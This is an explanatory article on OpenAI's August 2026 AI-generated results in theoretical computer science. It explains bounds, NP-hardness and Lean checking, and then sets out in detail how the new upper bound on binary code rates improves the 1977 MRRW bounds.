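# OpenAI Astra's August 2026 results in theoretical computer science: codes, arithmetic circuits, lattice problems and quantum games

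## What OpenAI released and what a reader needs in order to judge it

On 1 August 2026 the AI company OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which studies what computers can compute and how much time, memory or communication they need. An AI model produced the arguments. The four results in theoretical computer science concern the size of error-correcting codes, how hard it is to compute a matrix function called the permanent, how hard it is to find the nearest point in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), and the chance that two players who share quantum entanglement win many copies of a game at once.

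### The release

OpenAI published the work in three parts. The 249-page manuscript, *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, contains the proofs. Each chapter is written like a research paper, with its own abstract, history and references. A companion document, *How the Ideas Came Together*, walks through how the model reached each proof. The third part is a set of Lean certificates, which are versions of the proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify step by step. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), the certificates cover all ten results and are on GitHub under an open licence.

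OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, credits the mathematics to an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model. The model found the arguments at a token cost of roughly $2,000. People at OpenAI worked with the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then translated each one into Lean. OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. It says the problems it selected had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

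An internal version of the model produced the proofs a month before OpenAI began releasing the public version, GPT-6 Astra. The phased release began on 3 September 2026, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Press accounts from that week, such as Axios' *AI is changing math*, credit the results to GPT-6 Astra.

An AI model wrote the walkthroughs after reading the original chains of thought (the text a model writes while it reasons) alongside the finished papers. They describe abandoned approaches that a finished proof leaves out, which helps a reader see why the proof takes the form it does. The chapter on codes explains why the model's first recurrence for binary codes was wrong, and the chapter on lattices describes a long detour before the final construction. But the walkthroughs are retellings, and the evidence for each theorem is in the manuscript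 and the certificates.

Two of the ten results give lower upper bounds, one on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space and the other on the size of binary and spherical codes. Two give better lower bounds. One is on the computation needed to find the permanent, and the other, which grows faster than earlier bounds, is on the multicolour Ramsey numbers, which concern unavoidable one-coloured triangles in coloured networks. Another result proves that repeating a quantum game makes the probability of winning fall exponentially, and another that even rough answers to the closest vector problem are hard to compute. A third proves Ehrhart's conjecture on the volume of convex bodies whose centre of mass is their only interior lattice point. Of the remaining three, one gives the first example of a non-sofic group, which is a group (a mathematical description of a set of symmetries)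 that shufflings of finitely many objects cannot approximate. One disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that a certain algebraic object identifies the group it came from, and one gives counterexamples to two conjectures about graphs that avoid given patterns.

### Bounds and growth rates

An upper bound is a value that a quantity has been proved not to exceed, and a lower bound is a value it has been proved not to fall below. For example, we can bound the size of the largest set of three-bit strings in which any two strings differ in at least two places. The set 000, 011, 101, 110 meets this condition, so the maximum is at least four. Two strings with the same first two bits would differ in at most one place, so no two strings in an allowed set can share their first two bits. Only four two-bit patterns exist, so the maximum is also at most four, and therefore exactly four.

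For longer strings, the known lower and upper bounds usually differ, and progress means narrowing the gap. The new theorem on codes reduces an upper bound, while the theorems on the permanent raise a lower bound on the resources needed to compute it. One method that stays within a given limit is enough to prove an upper bound on the resources a computation needs, but a lower bound has to hold for every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

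Most of these bounds describe how a quantity grows with the size n of the problem. f(n) = O(g(n)) means that f(n) is at most some constant times g(n) once n is large enough. f(n) = Ω(g(n)) means that f(n) is at least some positive constant times g(n) once n is large enough. For example, 3n² + 5n lies between 3n² and 4n² whenever n is 5 or more, so it is both O(n²) and Ω(n²), which mathematicians write as Θ(n²). A term written o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

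A better constant improves a bound by the same factor at every value of the size parameter n, while a better exponent improves it by a factor that grows with n. Suppose the upper bound on the size of a code of length n falls from 2^(0.40n) to 2^(0.39n). The new bound is half the old one at n = 100, 1,024 times smaller at n = 1,000, and about 10³⁰ times smaller at n = 10,000.

The notation also hides constants that a reader may want to know. One theorem in the manuscript raises the lower bound on one measure of the complexity of computing the permanent of an n × n matrix from Ω(n³) to Ω(n⁴/log n). Without constants, and with logarithms to base 2, the new bound is about 102 times the old one at n = 1,024 and about 52,000 times at n = 1,048,576. But the theorem's explicit bound is n⁴/(128 log₂ n) for n of at least 32, which exceeds n³ only when n is above about 1,330. Some improvements also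 grow slowly. The function log log n, which appears in another of the permanent results, equals 4 at n = 65,536 and reaches 6 only when n is about 18 billion billion.

### NP-hardness, reductions and approximation

The lattice result is a different kind of lower bound. It places the problem among those that computer scientists expect to have no fast algorithm.

The standard starting point is 3SAT. An instance is a list of clauses, each with at most three true-or-false variables or their negations joined by "or", and the task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. For example, setting z to true satisfies both "x or y or z" and "not x or not y or z". Checking a proposed assignment is easy even with thousands of clauses, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that finds a satisfying assignment for every formula that has one. Polynomial time means O(n^k) steps, where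 n is the length of the formula and k is fixed.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. 3SAT is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for filling in timetables and solving large sudoku-like puzzles, for example. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances of a problem, and many other instances may still be easy.

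Researchers prove that a new problem is NP-hard by reducing a known NP-hard problem to it. A reduction is a fast translation that turns each instance of the first problem into an instance of the second with the same answer. Suppose a map has ten towns. Four of them have no direct roads between them exactly when the other six include an end of every road. A fast way to decide whether six such towns exist therefore also decides whether four such towns exist. A reduction from 3SAT to the closest vector problem shows that the closest vector problem is at least as hard as 3SAT, but a reduction in the other direction would not.

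An approximate answer is often good enough. An algorithm for a minimisation problem has approximation factor γ if the value of its answer is always at most γ times the smallest possible value. For example, if the nearest lattice point is at distance 10 from the target, an algorithm with factor 2 may return any lattice point within distance 20.

To prove that approximation within a factor γ is hard, a reduction must turn a satisfiable 3SAT formula into a lattice and a target at distance at most r, and an unsatisfiable formula into a lattice and a target at distance greater than γr. An algorithm with factor γ would then find a lattice point within γr of the target only in the first case, so its output would decide 3SAT. An ordinary reduction may leave almost no difference between the two distances, which proves only that the exact problem is hard. The ratio γ is called the hardness factor,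 and a larger factor means that even less accurate approximations are hard to compute.

### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language that can express mathematical statements and their proofs. Its core, the kernel, checks whether each step of a proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems by fixed logical rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2a and 2b and their sum as 2(a + b), and the kernel accepts the proof once each step is justified. Someone who wants to leave a step for later writes "sorry" in its place. OpenAI states in its repository that none of the ten certificates contains a "sorry", according to SiliconANGLE.

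The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ cannot equal cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2. A Lean version that covers all natural numbers a, b and c is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, though no proof of it could pass.

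A second kind of mismatch, in which the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem at all, is more common in practice. OpenAI released a much larger collection of 722 papers in October 2026, and Xena counted about 290 with Lean code. Around 38 of those have this mismatch, though some of their code proves intermediate results. OpenAI had not claimed that the code in these papers stated the main theorems. The figures don't cover the ten August proofs, but they show why a reader still has to compare the Lean statement with the theorem as the paper words it, even though a certificate removes the worry that a long calculation hides a gap.

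### From a headline to a judgement

To judge a result, a reader needs the exact question it answers, since a small change in wording can determine whether the question was still open. For quantum games that players cannot always win, Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen proved in 2017 that the chance of winning every repetition falls exponentially with the number of repetitions if the referee first modifies the game. The open question was whether this also holds for unmodified games.

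A reader next needs the best earlier result and its date. For binary codes, the earlier record is a pair of bounds from 1977. The second is never weaker than the first and is sometimes stronger, so a theorem that beat only the first would not be a record at every distance. The new theorem's conditions matter just as much. For example, the n⁴/log n bound for the permanent applies to formulas, which must recompute an intermediate result each time they need it. The bound for circuits, which can reuse results, is much weaker.

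The reader can then turn to the proof, and it is best to start with a small case. The manuscript includes several, among them a four-by-four permanent in which a choice of constants makes all the unwanted terms cancel. A case of that size tests one mechanism but gives no useful lower bound by itself, and the general argument has to reproduce the cancellation on much larger matrices. The reader also needs to know what other researchers have done with a result, because a second proof, a sharper bound or the discovery of an error can change its standing within weeks.

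By these standards the results in theoretical computer science differ a good deal in what they close.

| Problem | Best earlier general result | New theorem | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary codes | Upper bounds of 1977 | Smaller exponent at every fixed relative distance between 0 and 1/2 | Moves a bound |
| Spherical codes | Upper bound of 1978 | Smaller exponent at every fixed angle between 0° and 90° | Moves a bound |
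| Permanent, circuits without division | Ω(n²) | Ω(n² log log n) | Moves a bound |
| Permanent, formulas | Ω(n³), without division | Ω(n⁴/log n), even with division | Moves a bound |
| Closest vector problem | NP-hard within n^(a/log log n) for some constant a > 0 (2003) | NP-hard within n^(1/400) | Settles whether some fixed power of n is NP-hard; the best power stays open |
| Repeated quantum games | Polynomial decay for every two-player game (2016) | Exponential decay for every finite two-player, one-round game | Settles the question; the best rate stays open |

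The quantum result answers a yes-or-no question that was explicitly open by 2004. The closest vector result also answers one, because its hardness factor has a fixed exponent of 1/400, while the exponent in the earlier factor shrinks towards zero as n grows. The true values for codes and the permanent remain unknown. The central question about the permanent, whether polynomial-size circuits can compute it, also remains open, because a lower bound slightly above n² is compatible with either answer.

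## Binary codes: what the problem asks and where it had stood since 1977

A binary code is a set of n-bit strings called codewords. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions where they differ, and a code's minimum distance d is the smallest distance between any two distinct codewords. If a sender transmits only codewords, flipping fewer than d bits cannot turn one codeword into another, so the receiver can detect the errors and sometimes correct them.

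For example, 128 of the 256 strings of eight bits contain an even number of 1s. Flipping one bit makes that number odd, so any two of the 128 strings differ in at least two places. No code of length 8 with minimum distance 2 is larger, because no two codewords can share their first seven bits, and only 2⁷ = 128 patterns of seven bits exist. A₂(n, d) denotes the largest number of codewords that length n and minimum distance d allow, so A₂(8, 2) = 128.

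With distance 2, the receiver can detect one error but not correct it. The string 10000000 is not a codeword, but the sender may have sent 00000000, 11000000 or any of six other codewords one flip away. In general, a code with minimum distance d corrects every pattern of fewer than d/2 errors. After e errors, the received string is at distance e from the codeword sent and at least d − e from every other codeword, which is larger than e when e is below d/2.

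Greater distance leaves room for fewer codewords. The rate of a code is the base-2 logarithm of the number of codewords, divided by n, so it measures how much information each transmitted bit carries. The 128 strings above have rate 7/8. The code containing only 00000000 and 11111111 has distance 8 and corrects three errors, but its rate is 1/8.

To study long codes, coding theorists fix the relative distance δ = d/n and let n grow. R₂(δ) is the highest rate that binary codes of relative distance at least δ can achieve as n goes to infinity. Nobody knows its value for any δ strictly between 0 and 1/2.

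### The floor

Gilbert in 1952 and Varshamov in 1957 gave the lower bound that still stands. One picks any string as a codeword, crosses out every string at distance less than d from it, picks another from those left, and repeats until none remain. Each pick crosses out at most V strings, where V is the number of strings within distance d − 1 of a given one, so the process yields at least 2ⁿ/V codewords. For n = 8 and d = 2, V is 9, and the bound guarantees 29 codewords, while the true maximum is 128.

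For large n, V is about 2^(H(δ)n), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy function. Therefore R₂(δ) ≥ 1 − H(δ). The bound is 0.531 at δ = 0.1 and 0.189 at δ = 0.25. The number of strings with exactly pn ones is also about 2^(H(p)n).

### Ceilings from counting

Hamming's 1950 upper bound comes from the error-correction argument. Balls of radius just under d/2 around the codewords cannot overlap, and they must all fit among the 2ⁿ strings, so R₂(δ) ≤ 1 − H(δ/2).

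Elias and Bassalygo improved this by looking at codewords of a single weight, the weight of a string being its number of 1s. Flipping the same chosen positions in every codeword leaves all distances unchanged. Averaged over all 2ⁿ choices of positions, the number of codewords that end up with weight w is M·C(n, w)/2ⁿ, where M is the size of the code and C(n, w) the number of strings of weight w. Some choice does at least as well as the average. If A(n, d, w) is the largest size of a code with distance d in which every codeword has weight w, it follows that

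M ≤ 2ⁿ · A(n, d, w) / C(n, w).

A short count shows that A(n, d, w) stays bounded when w is small enough. Take m codewords of weight w = αn. A position in which a fraction p of them have a 1 adds 2p(1 − p)m² to the sum of distances over all ordered pairs. The fractions average α, so the whole sum is at most 2α(1 − α)nm². Each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different codewords contributes at least δn. If 2α(1 − α) is less than δ, these two facts keep m below a constant that does not depend on n. The threshold is α = (1 − √(1 − 2δ))/2, which gives the Bassalygo–Elias bound:

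R₂(δ) ≤ 1 − H((1 − √(1 − 2δ))/2).

It has the form of Hamming's bound with a larger radius. At δ = 0.25, Hamming's radius is 0.125n and this one is 0.146n.

### Delsarte's method

In the early 1970s Philippe Delsarte turned the search for upper bounds into a search for polynomials. The derivation here follows Guruswami and Narayanan's 2010 lecture notes, *Fourier Transform, MacWillams identities, and LP bound*.

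For a fixed string z, each codeword x gets the sign +1 if it has an even number of 1s in the places where z has a 1, and −1 otherwise. The sum of these signs over the code has a square that cannot be negative. Expanding the square gives a sum over ordered pairs of codewords x and y, and the term for each pair depends only on the places where x and y differ.

Now add these squares over all strings z of weight ℓ. By symmetry, the contribution of a pair depends only on its distance i. It equals the Krawtchouk polynomial

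K_ℓ(i) = Σⱼ (−1)ʲ C(i, j) C(n − i, ℓ − j).

The simplest cases are K₀(i) = 1 and K₁(i) = n − 2i. For every code and every ℓ, the sum of K_ℓ(distance between x and y) over all ordered pairs (x, y) of codewords, including pairs with x = y, is at least zero.

To get a cap on the size M of the code, choose a polynomial F(i) = f₀K₀(i) + f₁K₁(i) + … + fₙKₙ(i) that meets two conditions:

- f₀ is positive and no other coefficient is negative.
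- F(i) ≤ 0 at every distance i from d to n.

Let S be the sum of F(distance between x and y) over all ordered pairs. Pairs of different codewords add nothing positive to S, and the M pairs with x = y add F(0) each, so S ≤ M·F(0). On the other hand, the K₀ part of F contributes f₀M² to S and the other parts contribute nothing negative, so S ≥ f₀M². Hence

M ≤ F(0)/f₀.

The set 000, 011, 101, 110 from the previous section is a good first test. With n = 3 and d = 2, the function F(i) = 1 + K₁(i) = 4 − 2i is 0 at distance 2 and −2 at distance 3. Since F(0) = 4 and f₀ = 1, the cap is 4, which is the size of the set. For n = 8 and d = 2, the coefficients f_ℓ = (8 − ℓ)/128 give an F that is 8 at distance 0, 1 at distance 1 and 0 at every distance from 2 to 8. Since f₀ = 1/16, the cap is 8 × 16 = 128, which is again the exact maximum.

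The first of these polynomials works whenever d is more than half of n. Its general form is F(i) = 2d − n + K₁(i), which gives the cap 2d/(2d − n), Plotkin's bound of 1960. To extend the bound to smaller distances, we can sort the codewords into groups by their first n − 2d + 1 bits. The codewords in each group differ only in the remaining 2d − 1 bits, so each group has at most 2d members, and R₂(δ) ≤ 1 − 2δ.

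The rate therefore falls to zero at δ = 1/2, and no code of positive rate can correct every pattern of errors in a quarter of its bits. Random errors are much less damaging, as Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026) point out in *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels*. If a channel flips each bit independently with probability 1/4, there are codes of any rate below 1 − H(1/4) ≈ 0.189 with an arbitrarily small chance of decoding failure.

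### The two bounds of 1977

Polynomials of low degree give weak caps for long codes. Robert McEliece, Eugene Rodemich, Howard Rumsey and Lloyd Welch, in work carried out at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, found much better ones and published them in *New upper bounds on the rate of a code* (1977). Coding theorists call the two results the MRRW bounds. The first is

R₂(δ) ≤ H(1/2 − √(δ(1 − δ))).

*Comments on the Recent Improvements of the MRRW Bounds* (Barg, 2026) restates a later proof that shows where the formula comes from. For each whole number L below n/2, the number of codewords is at most a modest factor times the number of strings of weight at most L, provided the largest eigenvalue of a certain (L + 1) × (L + 1) matrix is greater than 1 − 2δ. With a = L/n, that eigenvalue approaches 2√(a(1 − a)) as n grows. A smaller L gives a tighter bound but also a smaller eigenvalue, so a can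 go no lower than 1/2 − √(δ(1 − δ)). At δ = 0.1, for example, 2√(a(1 − a)) has to exceed 0.8, so a has to exceed 0.2. There are about 2^(H(0.2)n) strings of weight up to 0.2n, so the bound on the rate is H(0.2) = 0.722.

This is worse than the Bassalygo–Elias bound, which is 0.702 at the same distance. The second MRRW bound combines the two ideas. It starts from the inequality between general codes and codes of a single weight, but bounds A(n, d, w) with Delsarte's method. It uses Hahn polynomials, which suit strings of equal weight, instead of Krawtchouk polynomials. With this method, the weight no longer has to be so small that only a bounded number of codewords fit.

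The resulting bound on the rate is a sum of two terms. Restricting the code to weight αn costs 1 − H(α), and the cap on the restricted code adds its own exponent. At δ = 0.25, weight 0.313n costs 0.1035 and the cap adds 0.2502, for a total of 0.3537. The first MRRW bound there is 0.3546. In full, with g(x) = H((1 − √(1 − x))/2), the second bound is

R₂(δ) ≤ the minimum, over u from 0 to 1 − 2δ, of 1 + g(u²) − g(u² + 2δu + 2δ).

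Setting u = 0 gives the Bassalygo–Elias bound and setting u = 1 − 2δ gives the first MRRW bound, so the second MRRW bound is never weaker than either. According to Barg, it is strictly better than the first MRRW bound for δ below about 0.273 and equal to it for larger δ.

| Bound on R₂(δ) | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Plotkin, upper | 0.8000 | 0.5000 |
| Hamming, upper | 0.7136 | 0.4564 |
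| Bassalygo–Elias, upper | 0.7019 | 0.3991 |
| First MRRW, upper | 0.7219 | 0.3546 |
| Second MRRW, upper | 0.6927 | 0.3537 |
| Gilbert–Varshamov, lower | 0.5310 | 0.1887 |

The best 1977 upper bound on the rate exceeds the lower bound by 0.162 at δ = 0.1 and by 0.165 at δ = 0.25. For codes of length 1,000 with relative distance 0.1, the bounds correspond to about 2⁶⁹³ and 2⁵³¹ codewords, which differ by a 49-digit factor. At δ = 0.25, the upper bound on the rate is nearly twice the lower bound.

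### Why the exponents did not move

Work on the Gilbert–Varshamov lower bound produced only small gains for binary codes. In 2004 Jiang and Vardy raised the number of codewords it guarantees by a factor of order n, but the effect on the rate vanishes as n grows. For larger alphabets, Tsfasman, Vlăduţ and Zink used algebraic geometry in 1982 to build codes that beat the bound exponentially when the number of symbols is a perfect square of at least 49. Nobody has found a comparable construction for binary codes.

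Much of the work on the upper bound reproved the first MRRW bound by other methods. Navon and Samorodnitsky (2007), in *Linear programming bounds for codes via a covering argument*, derived it from a geometric fact. The argument is simplest for a linear code, in which the bitwise sum of two codewords is again a codeword. Its dual consists of all strings that share an even number of 1s with every codeword, and the sizes of the code and its dual multiply to 2ⁿ. If the code has distance d, balls of radius about n/2 − √(d(n − d)) around the dual's codewords cover at least 1/n of all strings. The dual must therefore be large, so the code must be small. The same radius appears in the MRRW formula. Proofs of this kind explained the bound better but did not improve it.

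Other researchers built stronger programs than Delsarte's, which uses only the distances between pairs of codewords. Schrijver added constraints on triples in 2005, and he and two colleagues later added constraints on quadruples. These programs improve the upper bound for many particular lengths, and some families of programs give A₂(n, d) exactly with enough constraints. But a bound on R₂(δ) needs a good solution for every large n. Gay, Jeronimo and Liu (2026), in *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds*, identify this as the main obstacle, because nobody could work out how the stronger programs' best values grow with n. A similar series of programs for linear codes does not help with codes in general, because it reduces to Delsarte's program without the assumption of linearity. Researchers did get better exponents for some restricted families of codes, such as linear codes whose parity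 checks each involve only a few bits.

There was also evidence that Delsarte's method could not improve the 1977 bound. In *Numerical Results on the Asymptotic Rate of Binary Codes* (2001), Barg and Jaffe solved his linear program by computer for length 1,000 and concluded that it was unlikely to yield major improvements. In 2008 Barg and Nogin looked for the best polynomial of the type that MRRW had used, a linear factor times a single square, and arrived at the MRRW polynomial again. Many thought that the program could not give a better bound. The August 2026 theorem gives one using the same program, with a polynomial of a different type. Barg now says that the numerical precision available in 2001 was too low to reveal the difference.

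## The new bound on binary codes and how it is proved

For every relative distance δ strictly between 0 and 1/2, the August 2026 theorem gives

R₂(δ) ≤ min(κ_H(δ), κ_CW(δ)) < M₂(δ),

where M₂(δ) is the second MRRW bound of 1977. The two new functions come from the same idea. For κ_H, the proof applies it to all strings of n bits at once (the "whole cube"), and for κ_CW it applies the idea to strings of a single weight.

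κ_H(δ) is the smallest value of H(a) − H(b) over all numbers 0 ≤ b < a ≤ 1/2 that satisfy

2(a − b)(1 − a − b)/√(a(1 − a)) ≥ 1 − 2δ.

If b is 0, the left side is 2√(a(1 − a)), and the smallest possible H(a) is the first MRRW bound. Any improvement therefore requires a positive b. The formula for κ_CW has more parameters and comes later in this section.

### One vector for each codeword

Barg presents the new proof as an extension of a 2006 argument by Barg and Nogin for the first MRRW bound. That argument turns codewords into nearly perpendicular vectors, then uses the fact that a D-dimensional space has at most D mutually perpendicular directions.

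The first step is to replace each bit 0 by +1 and each bit 1 by −1, so that a word x becomes a list of signs x₁, …, xₙ. For two words x and y, t(x, y) denotes the average of the products x₁y₁, …, xₙyₙ. It equals 1 − 2 × (distance between x and y)/n, so it is 1 when the words are equal and −1 when they differ in every position. In a code of relative distance δ, any two different codewords have t(x, y) ≤ s, where s = 1 − 2δ.

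Next, each set S of positions gives one coordinate, the product of the signs of x in those positions. These products are the signs from Delsarte's method. The C(n, i) coordinates for sets of size i form the i-th Fourier level. Level 0 has one coordinate, which is always 1, level 1 is the word itself, and level 2 has a coordinate for each pair of positions. The vector for a codeword consists of levels 0 to L, with a suitable weight on each level, so it has dimension D = C(n, 0) + … + C(n, L).

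The code 000, 011, 101, 110 is small enough to check by hand. With L = 1, each codeword gets four coordinates:

- 000 becomes (0.605, 0.460, 0.460, 0.460).
- 011 becomes (0.605, 0.460, −0.460, −0.460).

Both vectors have length 1. Their inner product is 0.155, and its square is 0.024. The same is true of every other pair in this code, so the four vectors are close to perpendicular.

The level weights come from a matrix that describes how neighbouring levels are linked. Multiplying a product by one more sign x_r either adds r to the set S or, if r is already there, removes it, because x_r² = 1. So it always leads from level i to level i − 1 or i + 1. The matrix is therefore tridiagonal, which means that it has nonzero entries only on the diagonal and directly beside it. Here the diagonal is zero too, and the entry that links levels i and i + 1 is √((i + 1)(n − i))/n. If λ is the largest eigenvalue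 of this matrix (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector) and λ is greater than s, the number N of codewords satisfies

N ≤ (1 − s)/(λ − s) × D.

In the three-bit example, s = −1/3 and D = 4. The matrix has a single link, √3/3, so λ is 0.577. The cap is 5.86, which allows at most five codewords, while the true maximum is four.

### From a vector to a subspace

The new proof assigns each codeword a subspace of the same D-dimensional space instead of a single vector. If every subspace has dimension m, at most D/m of them can be mutually perpendicular, so a large m gives a much smaller cap on the number of codewords. The difficulty is finding large subspaces that overlap very little when the codewords are far apart.

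The construction uses one basis vector e_S for each set S of positions. The adding map sends e_S to the sum of all basis vectors whose set is S with one extra position, and the deleting map sends it to the sum of those whose set is S with one position removed. The harmonic space E_k consists of the linear combinations of level-k basis vectors that the deleting map sends to zero.

For four positions and k = 2, for example, E₂ contains

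e₁₂ + e₃₄ − e₁₃ − e₂₄.

If we delete one position from each pair in all possible ways, e₁ appears once with a plus sign (from e₁₂) and once with a minus sign (from e₁₃). The same happens for e₂, e₃ and e₄, so all the terms cancel.

The dimension of E_k is C(n, k) − C(n, k − 1), which is 1 for k = 0 and n − 1 for k = 1. For n = 100 and k = 10, it is about 15 trillion.

For every i from k to n − k, applying the adding map i − k times to E_k and rescaling gives a copy of E_k inside level i, with all lengths and angles preserved. For example, with four positions, e₁ − e₂ in level 1 becomes (e₁₃ + e₁₄ − e₂₃ − e₂₄)/√2 in level 2. The e₁₂ terms cancel, and both vectors have length √2.

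These copies do not yet depend on a codeword. Multiplying the coefficient of each e_S by the product of the signs of x at the positions in S gives the copies for a codeword x. The proof then combines the copies in levels k to L into one subspace, again with a weight on each level. This subspace has dimension m = dim E_k and lies in a space of dimension D = C(n, k) + … + C(n, L). The bit flips that turn x into y also turn the subspace for x into the subspace for y. When k is 0, the subspace is the line through the vector from the older argument.

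To measure how much two of these subspaces overlap, let P_x be the matrix that projects every vector onto the subspace for x. The overlap is

K(x, y) = tr(P_x P_y),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The overlap is m when x = y, 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular, and never negative. For two lines it is the squared inner product, which was 0.024 in the three-bit example.

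The construction treats all positions and both bit values alike, so K(x, y) depends only on the distance between x and y. This keeps the argument within Delsarte's method, which uses only distances between pairs of codewords. Schrijver's 2005 program also used larger harmonic spaces, but it built them around one fixed point and therefore needed constraints on triples. According to Barg, nobody had anticipated that a subspace moving with the codeword would need only pairs. Barg adds that the idea came from the AI system, if OpenAI's account of how the argument arose is accurate.

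### The counting argument

The levels k to L again have a tridiagonal matrix with zeros on the diagonal. The entry that links levels i and i + 1 is now

(i − k + 1)(n − i − k) / (n√((i + 1)(n − i))).

For k = 0 this simplifies to the earlier entry. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue. The main step of the proof is to show that, for every code, the sum of (t(x, y) − λ)K(x, y) over all ordered pairs (x, y) of codewords, including those with x = y, is at least zero.

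The bound follows from this fact in a few lines. Suppose λ is greater than s, and let T be the sum of (t(x, y) − s)K(x, y) over the same ordered pairs.

Each pair of different codewords x and y has t(x, y) ≤ s and K(x, y) ≥ 0, so it adds at most 0 to T. Each of the N pairs with x = y adds (1 − s)m, so T ≤ N(1 − s)m.

On the other hand, t − s is the sum of t − λ and λ − s. The t − λ part contributes at least zero to T, so T is at least (λ − s) times the sum of all the overlaps. The sum of the overlaps equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the matrix we get by adding all the P_x. This matrix has D eigenvalues, which add up to Nm. The sum of the squares of D numbers with a fixed total is smallest when the numbers are equal, so the sum of the overlaps is at least N²m²/D.

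Together, the two estimates give

N ≤ (1 − s)/(λ − s) × D/m.

Barg reads this as a packing bound. D/m is the number of perpendicular subspaces that would fit, and the first factor allows for the slight overlap between the subspaces. The inequality holds for codes of any finite length.

The idea for proving the main step is to give each codeword x an array of numbers Θ_x such that the inner product of Θ_x and Θ_y (the sum of the products of matching entries) equals (t(x, y) − λ)K(x, y). The sum of these inner products over all pairs is then the squared length of the sum of all the Θ_x, so it cannot be negative.

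The array Θ_x is a difference, L_x − √λ G_x. L_x consists of n copies of P_x, with the r-th copy multiplied by x_r/√n. The inner product of L_x and L_y is therefore t(x, y)K(x, y). To get G_x, we apply a length-preserving map to P_x, so the inner product of G_x and G_y is K(x, y). The proof chooses this map so that the inner product of L_x and G_y is √λ K(x, y). Expanding the product of the two differences gives

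tK − λK − λK + λK = (t − λ)K.

The length-preserving map combines the adding and deleting maps and records which position changed. If the record is "position r, new set S", then r is in S after an addition and not in S after a deletion. An addition and a deletion therefore never produce the same record, so the two parts of the map are perpendicular. The weights that make the whole map preserve length come from the eigenvector for λ.

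This also explains why Barg and Nogin's 2008 search, which allowed only a single square, missed the bound. The new proof multiplies the linear factor t − s by K, a sum of m² squares. When k is positive, none of these squares works on its own, because none is a function of distance. Their sum is a function of distance, but Barg still regards an explicit formula for it as an open question.

### Where the saving comes from

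For long codes, let k be about bn and L about an. Then D is about 2^(H(a)n) and m is about 2^(H(b)n), so D/m is about 2^((H(a) − H(b))n). Using subspaces instead of vectors lowers the exponent by H(b)n.

The saving has a cost. The largest eigenvalue depends mainly on the entries near level L, which are nearly equal to each other, and it tends to twice their value:

2(a − b)(1 − a − b)/√(a(1 − a)).

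This is the expression in the definition of κ_H. A positive b makes it smaller, so we have to raise a to keep it above 1 − 2δ, and that raises H(a).

*How the Ideas Came Together* gives a case that one can check with a calculator, δ = 4/13. Here 1 − 2δ is 5/13, or 0.3846. The 1977 bound is H(1/26) = 0.2352, since the first and second MRRW bounds agree at this distance. Now take a = 1/25 and b = 1/1500. The eigenvalue tends to 0.3851, which is just large enough. The new bound on the rate is

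H(1/25) − H(1/1500) = 0.2423 − 0.0080 = 0.2343.

Raising a from 1/26 to 1/25 adds 0.0071 to the bound, and the subspaces subtract 0.0080. The walkthrough also shows, without relying on rounding, that the new bound is less than 469/2000 and the old bound is greater.

The same trade works at every distance if b is small enough. At δ = 4/13, a small b raises a by about 2.2b, which raises H(a) by about 10b. The saving H(b) is roughly b × (log₂(1/b) + 1.44), which is 12b at b = 1/1500. As b shrinks, log₂(1/b) grows without limit, while the increase in H(a) stays near 10b. Other distances have a different constant in place of 10, but the saving still exceeds the increase when b is small enough. This proves that κ_H is strictly below the first MRRW bound for every δ between 0 and 1/2.

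The best b is usually not tiny. At δ = 0.25, it is about 0.004, with a about 0.076. This value of a is larger than in the first MRRW bound, which raises the bound by about 0.033, but the subspaces lower it by about 0.037. Together, these changes lower the bound from 0.3546 to 0.3504.

### A matrix that looked right

The formula for the matrix entries is easy to get wrong. According to *How the Ideas Came Together*, the model's first guess for the entry that links levels i and i + 1 was

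√((i − k + 1)(n − i − k))/n.

This is true for k = 0 but not for k = 1, although one would expect it by analogy with known families of polynomials. A counterexample for k = 1 is the code of all length-8 strings with an even number of 1s.

This code has δ = 1/4 and s = 1/2. With k = 1 and L = 7, the subspaces have dimension 7 and the whole space has dimension 254. The bound becomes

N ≤ 0.5/(λ − 0.5) × 254/7.

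The guessed matrix has λ = 3/4, which gives N ≤ 508/7, or about 73. But the code has 128 words, so the guess must be wrong. The correct matrix has smaller entries and λ ≈ 0.5693, which gives N ≤ 261.8.

The corrected bound is true but useless at this length, because only 256 eight-bit strings exist. A slightly smaller λ can matter a lot when λ is close to s. In long codes this factor stays bounded while D/m changes exponentially, and the new method helps only for such codes.

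Barg points out that the guessed matrix describes how multiplication by t(x, ·) acts on vectors in the moving subspaces. It agrees with the matrix in the proof for k = 0, but for larger k its largest eigenvalue is bigger than that of the proof's matrix, and the proof that the sum of (t − λ)K is at least zero no longer applies. As the code length grows, the largest eigenvalue of the guessed matrix tends to 2√(a(1 − a) − b(1 − b)).

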